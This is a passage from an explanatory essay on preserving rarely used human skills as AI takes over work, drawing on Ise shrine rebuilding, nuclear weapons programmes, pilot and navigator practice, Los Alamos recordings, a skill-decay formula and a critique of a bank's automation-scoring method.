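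Kulveit and colleagues propose a measure that would apply before any attempt to take work back from AI. Governments could require AI systems, or what they produce, to be highly understandable to humans, so that people could still deal with the law and official procedures on their own. An office held to that standard might have to turn down a more accurate system because nobody could understand it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to get around such limits to grow with the benefits given up, and they see limits on AI's influence mostly as a way to gain time.

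## How can skills that are rarely used be kept alive?

Keeping AI systems understandable would gain little time if nobody could still do the work those systems do. A government that wants to be able to take the work back therefore has to pay people to practise it while machines do it. Some institutions have long faced this problem, and have responded by rebuilding a whole product on a schedule, designing things they did not plan to use, switching off the machine now and then, or filming and teaching the work. These methods preserve different skills, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

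### Rebuilding a shrine every twenty years

The carpenters of Ise Jingu, the most sacred shrine of Japan's Shinto religion, have the longest record of keeping such skills alive. About every twenty years they build new copies of the shrine's buildings beside the old ones. Priests then move the deity into the new sanctuary, and workers dismantle the old one. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, priests first held the ceremony in 690, and each rebuilding takes eight years and 14,000 pieces of timber. Craftspeople also remake 1,576 vestments and treasures. The current rebuilding, the 63rd, began in 2025 and will finish in 2033. It costs $390 million, according to The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years*, or nearly $20 million for each year of the cycle.

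Accounts differ on why Ise Jingu is rebuilt every twenty years. In Nikkei Asia's *A virtuous circle*, a spokesman for the shrine attributes the interval to the natural life of a thatched roof. Visit Mie's *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions* mentions a theory that it is linked to the time carpenters need to pass on their skills.

Whatever the original reason, the interval suits a working life. Someone who works from 20 to 65 will see two or three rebuildings, and could help as a learner at 20, do the skilled work at 40 and supervise at 60. For everyone to take part at least twice, once to learn and once to teach, the interval can be no longer than half a career, or about 22 years here. Usa Jingu, another large shrine, used to be rebuilt every 33 years, so some builders would have had only one chance to take part. According to MLIT,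 Japan's ministry of land and transport, this kind of rebuilding was once routine at large shrines but very expensive. Only Ise still renews all its main buildings in this way.

Rebuilding at Ise takes up eight or nine years of each twenty-year cycle, and ten carpenters' studios stay there permanently, so the carpenters do not go twenty years without practice. Other craftsmen stay in practice elsewhere. Kawai Takami, a thatcher who passed the tests to join the 62nd rebuilding and worked on it for three and a half years, told Kyoto Journal that he now spends most of his time on other traditional buildings and on teaching. He planned to return for the next rebuilding.

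Kawai also said that a good craftsman meets the specification exactly, while an artist adds something and so fails to meet it. Rebuilding Ise therefore preserves the skill of copying and the habits of cooperation among the more than 2,000 artisans who take part (National Geographic's 2026 count), but it gives them little practice in design. In this respect it resembles Ray Kidder's proposal to replace ageing warheads with identical copies of tested ones.

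Thirteen centuries of rebuilding are good evidence that the method works, but prolonged warfare kept anyone from rebuilding the Inner Shrine between 1462 and 1585. By then, everyone who had worked on the last rebuilding was long dead. The new builders probably relied on carpenters who had kept building in wood elsewhere, and perhaps on records, but nobody can check how closely their work matched the earlier shrine. The gap was longer than the two generations in MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, which suggests that people can revive a lost practice if a related trade survives. It also makes it harder to argue that the twenty-year cycle alone kept the skill alive.

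### Designing weapons without deploying them

Congress set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in a law for the 2016 financial year to keep American weapons specialists in practice. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* requires the energy secretary to "continually exercise" every capability needed to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. One of the program's six objectives is to transfer "knowledge, skills, and direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. Others include building prototypes, planning how to certify a weapon without an explosive test, and practising coordination between the weapons agency, NNSA, and the Department of Defense. Practising coordination would exercise what Benjamin Sims called transactional knowledge.

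If the laboratories did all this, they would keep up more of their skills than the carpenters of Ise do, because designers would practise making design choices as well as copying. But the public record is thin. Scheber (2025), in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*, reports that NNSA's annual reports had acknowledged the programme but listed no specific actions under it, and that nobody has taken a new design from idea to prototype for decades. Extending the life of old warheads exercises only some of the skills at a time. An experienced designer had suggested about twelve large non-nuclear experiments a year, but the laboratories carried out four in 2013, seven in 2014 and four in 2023.

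Scheber wants the government to rebuild the whole weapons complex faster, so a gloomy account helps his case. Much of the programme's work may also be secret. But if the programme had given a new generation direct experience of every stage, which is the purpose of the law, NNSA would have had good reason to tell Congress.

The programme has also been small. Around 2020, Congress gave it tens of millions of dollars a year, well under one percent of the weapons budget. Williams, the head of NNSA, has requested $499 million for related work called Rapid and Advanced Capabilities in the 2027 financial year, less than two percent of his $27.4 billion request for weapons activities.

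His plans show why critics think such exercises may feed an arms race. NNSA intends to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver systems the military can field within another two. Foreign governments can't easily tell whether designers are practising or preparing to deploy, and cautious planners in Moscow or Beijing would probably assume the latter. Critics had raised a similar objection to the Sandia practice project that ended in 1998. However, a government that trusts its designers and factories may feel less need to keep thousands of spare warheads. The exercises could therefore help or hurt arms control, depending partly on whether they end with a drawing, a prototype or a new weapon.

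### Flying by hand and steering by the stars

Airline pilots let the autopilot fly most of each trip. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. It suggested doing this when the workload was low.

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which flying skills 16 airline pilots had kept, varying how much automation they could use in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read the instruments, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who fly by hand on a quiet day with the map switched on are therefore mainly practising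 skills they seem to keep anyway.

The study was small and did not show how well the pilots had done before they relied on automation. But its results fit the pooled research on skill decay, in which people retained physical skills better than mental ones. It also suggests that drill designers should first find out which parts of the job people do badly without the machine.

The US Navy had to bring back celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon, after letting the skill go. The Naval Academy began to drop its course in 1998 because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It restored some teaching in the 2015–16 academic year because an enemy might interfere with the satellites. Restarting was fairly easy, since the method was in textbooks and American merchant officers had kept learning it.

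No published test seems to show how well officers can still navigate by the sun and stars years after being taught. An officer who has taken a few sightings in class, with a satellite receiver in the next room, may be able to pass an exam and still struggle on a moving deck after a week of cloud. A drill becomes a mere ritual when nobody would notice if it failed. Rebuilding the Ise shrine is also a ritual, but failure would be noticed because the carpenters have to finish a building that stands up.

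### Films, courses and search tools

Los Alamos National Laboratory is trying to preserve skill mainly by recording and teaching it. The laboratory reports that over eight years a team has made more than 100 video recordings of staff, many close to retirement, explaining how they worked and made decisions. The team started about 26 years after the last US nuclear test. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, told the laboratory's magazine that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone".

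The TITANS course for weapons designers now lasts three years. Between 10 and 15 students spend up to 20 hours a week on it. The laboratory is adding recorded lectures and online homework on its classified network. Since 2019, about 4,000 employees have taken a much shorter introduction to nuclear weapons. Staff on the W93, the new warhead, have an online collection of what they need to learn, and they are writing down the reasons for their decisions so that the next team can understand them.

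Old files most often lack the reasons for decisions, which are easier to record during a project than to reconstruct later. But the evidence that all this works consists of comments from pleased staff and the laboratory's own estimates. For example, the laboratory calculates that the online collection saves 55 hours of searching for each newcomer working on the W93, which is about a week and a half of the five to ten years it takes to train a designer. Nobody has reported whether people who watch the recordings make better judgments than people who don't.

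Most of the courses would be less useful without the W93, which gives students a real warhead to work on. Williams expects its production to start in the mid-2030s.

| Method | What it keeps alive | What it leaves out | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the whole product | Copying by hand, and cooperation between trades | Designing anything new | Thirteen centuries, with a break of 124 years |
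| Designing without deploying | Potentially every stage up to a prototype | Production in large numbers | Few public results |
| Regular manual practice | Whatever people rehearse | Situations the drill avoids | One small simulator study, and no public test of navigators |
| Recording and teaching | Facts, methods and reasons for past decisions | Judgment that people gain by doing the work | Staff opinion and the laboratory's estimates |

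### How often people need to practise

Suppose a person without practice retains 97 percent of a skill each month, and an office decides that it must never fall below 80 percent of its full level. After seven months 81 percent is left, and after eight months 78 percent, so the person has to practise about every seven months. The general rule is:

months between sessions = ln(floor) ÷ ln(share retained each month)

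The answer depends heavily on the monthly figure, which nobody has measured for office work.

| Share retained each month | Where the value comes from | Months until 80 percent is left |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Invented | 22 |
| 97% | Invented | 7 |
| 96% | Benkard's estimate for an aircraft factory | 5 |
| 90% | Half of the accuracy gained in training lost after about 6.5 months | 2 |

The calculation also assumes that one session restores the whole skill. If each session made up only half of what was missing, the skill of a person who practised every seven months would eventually swing between about 84 percent just after a session and about 68 percent just before the next. To stay above 80 percent, they would have to practise a little more often than every four months.

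An office could measure how quickly its staff forget a skill by testing them just before each practice session. If they did no better than on the previous test, the interval was too long or the session too short. The tests should be unannounced, because revising the night before would hide how much people had forgotten.

### Keeping officials in practice when AI does the work

The tax office with an AI system is not in an arms race, but the other criticisms apply. It could have staff handle a quota of live cases by hand, schedule weeks without AI, or keep a separate human unit.

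Under a **live case quota**, officials assess a fixed share of new returns from start to finish before they see the system's answer. Suppose the quota is a tenth of the 100,000 returns a year that the office's 200 officials used to assess. The work would cost about 20 salaries however the office divided it. Sharing it among all 200 would give each official about one return a week, while giving it to 20 people full-time would let the other 180 forget how to assess returns.

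Neither choice gives people enough practice at rare cases. If a type of fraud appears in one return in 500, a full-time assessor will see it about once a year, and someone who does one return a week will see it about once in ten years. The office would have to pick some cases deliberately or reuse old ones. Total practice matters too. By the forgetting formula, an office that does a tenth of its old caseload ends up with a tenth of its old experience. At the learning rate used earlier, each return then takes about twice the work. Experienced officials may do better than this estimate, because people quickly relearn what they once knew well.

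Officials may also start to copy the system, perhaps by running a case through it before they answer. The office can detect this by including returns that investigators have shown the system got wrong. If officials make the same mistakes as the system, the quota has stopped working.

During a **week without AI**, the whole office works by hand. This tests what a quota does not, such as whether officials can open the files, whether specialist groups still know how to settle questions with each other, and how many cases people can get through. At the interval calculated above, the office would hold about two such weeks a year. For 200 people, that costs the equivalent of about eight salaries, which is less than the quota, but each person gets much less practice.

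Managers will be tempted to hold the weeks without AI in a quiet month, announce them early and put difficult tax returns aside. A backlog that the AI system clears the following Monday is a sign of failure, because it means officials did only the cases they could manage. Managers should also be suspicious of a week in which nothing goes wrong, at least in the first few years.

A **separate human unit** handles one class of returns all year, perhaps everything from one region, with its own investigators, managers and appeals. This option costs the most, but it also preserves the most skill, because its members keep working together and newcomers can learn from people who do the job every day. The office could also compare the unit's results with the system's if it sent returns to each at random. The unit has to be large enough to cover most of the specialist groups, since a unit of five would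 have the same limits as any small reserve.

A unit that keeps a rarely used skill alive can decline slowly while its results still look good. Its difficult cases may start going to the AI system, or the office may redesign its forms and databases without checking whether people can read them. The clearest sign of decline is staff records showing that nobody new has finished training for several years. The unit then depends on what its older members learned, and they may soon be unable to train successors.

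### Scoring a job before automating it

An office cannot keep people in practice at everything, so it needs a way to choose. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a method for making that choice before a role is automated. An analyst answers 40 questions about the role, and fixed formulas turn most of the answers into scores between 0 and 1.

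To be fully automated, a role must first have an expected net benefit from automation of at least 15 percent. It must then score below 0.70 on each of four risks. If it scores too high on lost tacit knowledge or lost resilience, people keep the work. If it scores too high on regulation, AI does the work under human supervision, and if it scores too high on public trust, a person decides with AI's help. Finally, a weighted average of the four scores must be below 0.60.

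The score for tacit knowledge is:

risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how much of a role's judgment people can write down. Irreversibility is higher if the role takes years to learn and few people hold the knowledge. Criticality is higher if mistakes are serious and other tasks depend on the role. Typing in invoices scores 0.00. The approval of major technical designs by senior staff scores 0.80, so people keep that work.

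Rodríguez Arias and colleagues agreed on the weights within their laboratory in early 2026 and say they did not fit them to data. They are checking the method against past automation decisions but have no results yet. They have not measured whether two analysts would answer the questions the same way. The weights therefore reflect what a group at one bank considers important and do not estimate how much harm automation does.

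The threshold can matter more than the weights. One of the paper's examples is a role that needs five years' experience and a good deal of expert judgment, and in which mistakes have serious consequences. Its three parts score 0.59, 0.44 and 0.64, for a total of 0.56, which passes because it is below the threshold of 0.70. The role would pass under any weights, since its total could never exceed 0.64. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues show that their example decisions stay the same if the threshold rises by 14 percent, but not that 0.70 is the right place to start.

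They also expect the tacit-knowledge risk to rise by 0.03 a year as staff lose practice. After five years the same role would score 0.71 and fail. If it otherwise passed every check, the method would approve automation now and require a review in year five. If staff kept 97 percent of their skill each month, they would have about 16 percent left by then. The software does not yet include this projection, but the rule calls for a review too late, because the office would learn that it should have kept its staff after they had lost most of their skill.

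One formula in Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' paper seems to be backwards. They argue that people make an organisation more resilient by catching new kinds of threat, but the formula gives a role a lower risk score if its holder catches such threats, which makes the role easier to automate. The difference is about 0.17 on the resilience score, more than the 0.12 by which their example incident-response role exceeds the threshold for staying in human hands.

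The method also warns an organisation when it has automated at least 80 percent of the time spent on a process, unless regulation requires a person at one or more steps. A loan office where a person must supervise the credit decision and AI does everything else would get no warning. That person might keep some skill at judging credit, but nobody would be practising the other four steps.

The method's timing is its most useful feature, because an organisation has to ask about tacit knowledge while the people who have it are still at work. Its weakest question for preserving skill is whether a manual backup exists, which the analyst answers yes or no. An office could answer yes because it has a manual that nobody has opened for ten years. It would learn more by recording when staff last did the work without the system, how many cases they finished and how many they got right.
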